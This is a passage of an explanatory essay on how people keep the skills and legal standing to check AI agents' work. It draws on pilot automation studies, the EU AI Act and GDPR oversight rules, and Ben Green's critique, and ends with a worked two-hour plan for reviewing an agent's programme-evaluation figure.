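Pilots had to maintain skills that a machine normally exercises long before office workers did. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept more of these thinking skills.

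Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to routes, but the two groups differ greatly in how much they practise.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to such concerns in 2013 with a safety alert recommending that pilots get opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload is low. US rules also require airlines to give pilots simulator training that includes hand-flown departures and arrivals. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people who work with AI need similar practice, and that employers should require it instead of relying on individual goodwill.

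If the findings about pilots carry over to office work, an analyst should practise deciding what to do about people missing from the data more than typing code. The official could do one evaluation each quarter without the agent, then have the agent do the same one and compare the results. This would take perhaps four afternoons a year and give her practice, a measure of her unassisted performance and four independent checks on the agent. Nobody has shown that four sessions a year are enough. Between sessions, she could use an AI that gives hints instead of answers, since the guided tutor in the Turkish school experiment did no detectable harm to what students could do alone.

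### What the law asks of the people who check

European law relies heavily on human checkers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most such systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation has to check which date applies to its system.

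Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An employer can't escape the restriction by having someone sign whatever the machine decides. As the World Economic Forum piece explains, regulators expect a reviewer who is free to reverse the machine's decision and knows enough to judge the evidence behind it.

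Neither article would likely make anyone check the labour official's figure, because it is used to evaluate a programme and not to make decisions about individuals. The council may still close a course based on the figure.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, and that person takes the blame when the algorithm fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review.

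A defender of the European rules can point out that Article 26 requires reviewers to be competent rather than assuming they are. Reviewers can also learn things that no system has on file, such as why a claimant missed an appointment. An agency that removed reviewers because they overlook many of the system's errors would also lose the corrections they make using such information.

The second point is a good reason to keep a person involved. The first works only if someone measures the competence. A certificate is weak evidence of it, since the physicians who did worse with flawed advice had all taken a course on evaluating AI output. Airports come closer to what Green asks for. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, officers at many European airports who find too few planted threats have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. An agency could apply the same rule to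 the people who review its AI system's decisions, and publish how many planted errors those reviewers find.

### Two hours to review the 8-point figure

Suppose the labour official has two hours to review the agent's analysis before the council meets. She has the original files, and the agent can still run whatever she asks. She might divide the time like this:

| Minutes | What she does | What it could reveal |
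| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Writes down the numbers she expects and the choices that worry her | A job status for people nobody reached |
| 20 | Reads the plan, the list of assumptions and the first part of the log | An early wrong turn |
| 40 | Traces 20 random trainees from the original files to the final table | Mismatched records, made-up entries |
| 15 | Adds an invented trainee with no job record and reruns the code | The rule for missing people |
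| 25 | Has the agent run all 48 analyses and looks at the choices that change the answer | How much the 8 points depend on the method |
| 10 | Compares each sentence of the report with its number | Claims that the analysis doesn't support |

Tracing records gets the largest share because it depends least on what the agent wrote about its own work. If the files don't match, she will probably notice within the first two or three trainees she traces. She also has an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 100 people the office couldn't reach. With the invented trainee, she can test for the same problem without relying on luck.

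She might trace the records in two sittings. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits airport officers to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time to prevent a decline in performance, but that little is known about how performance changes over time.

If 10 of the 1,000 trainees had a wrong job status for some other reason, she would have only an 18 percent chance of drawing any of them. She can accept that risk because 10 people can't change the result by more than one percentage point. Mistakes that don't show in any single record are more dangerous. The people in the comparison group may have been less eager to work than those who signed up for the course, in which case all 48 analyses could include the effect of the trainees' own motivation in the estimated effect of the course. The employment files may leave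 out people who work for cash. She and the agent may also have both left a defensible choice off the list.

She would also still not know how many of the 100 people have jobs, because matching their names against tax records takes longer than two hours. But she could tell the council that, with this comparison group, the effect is between −2 and +8 points depending on that number, and ask it to wait for the tax records before it votes.
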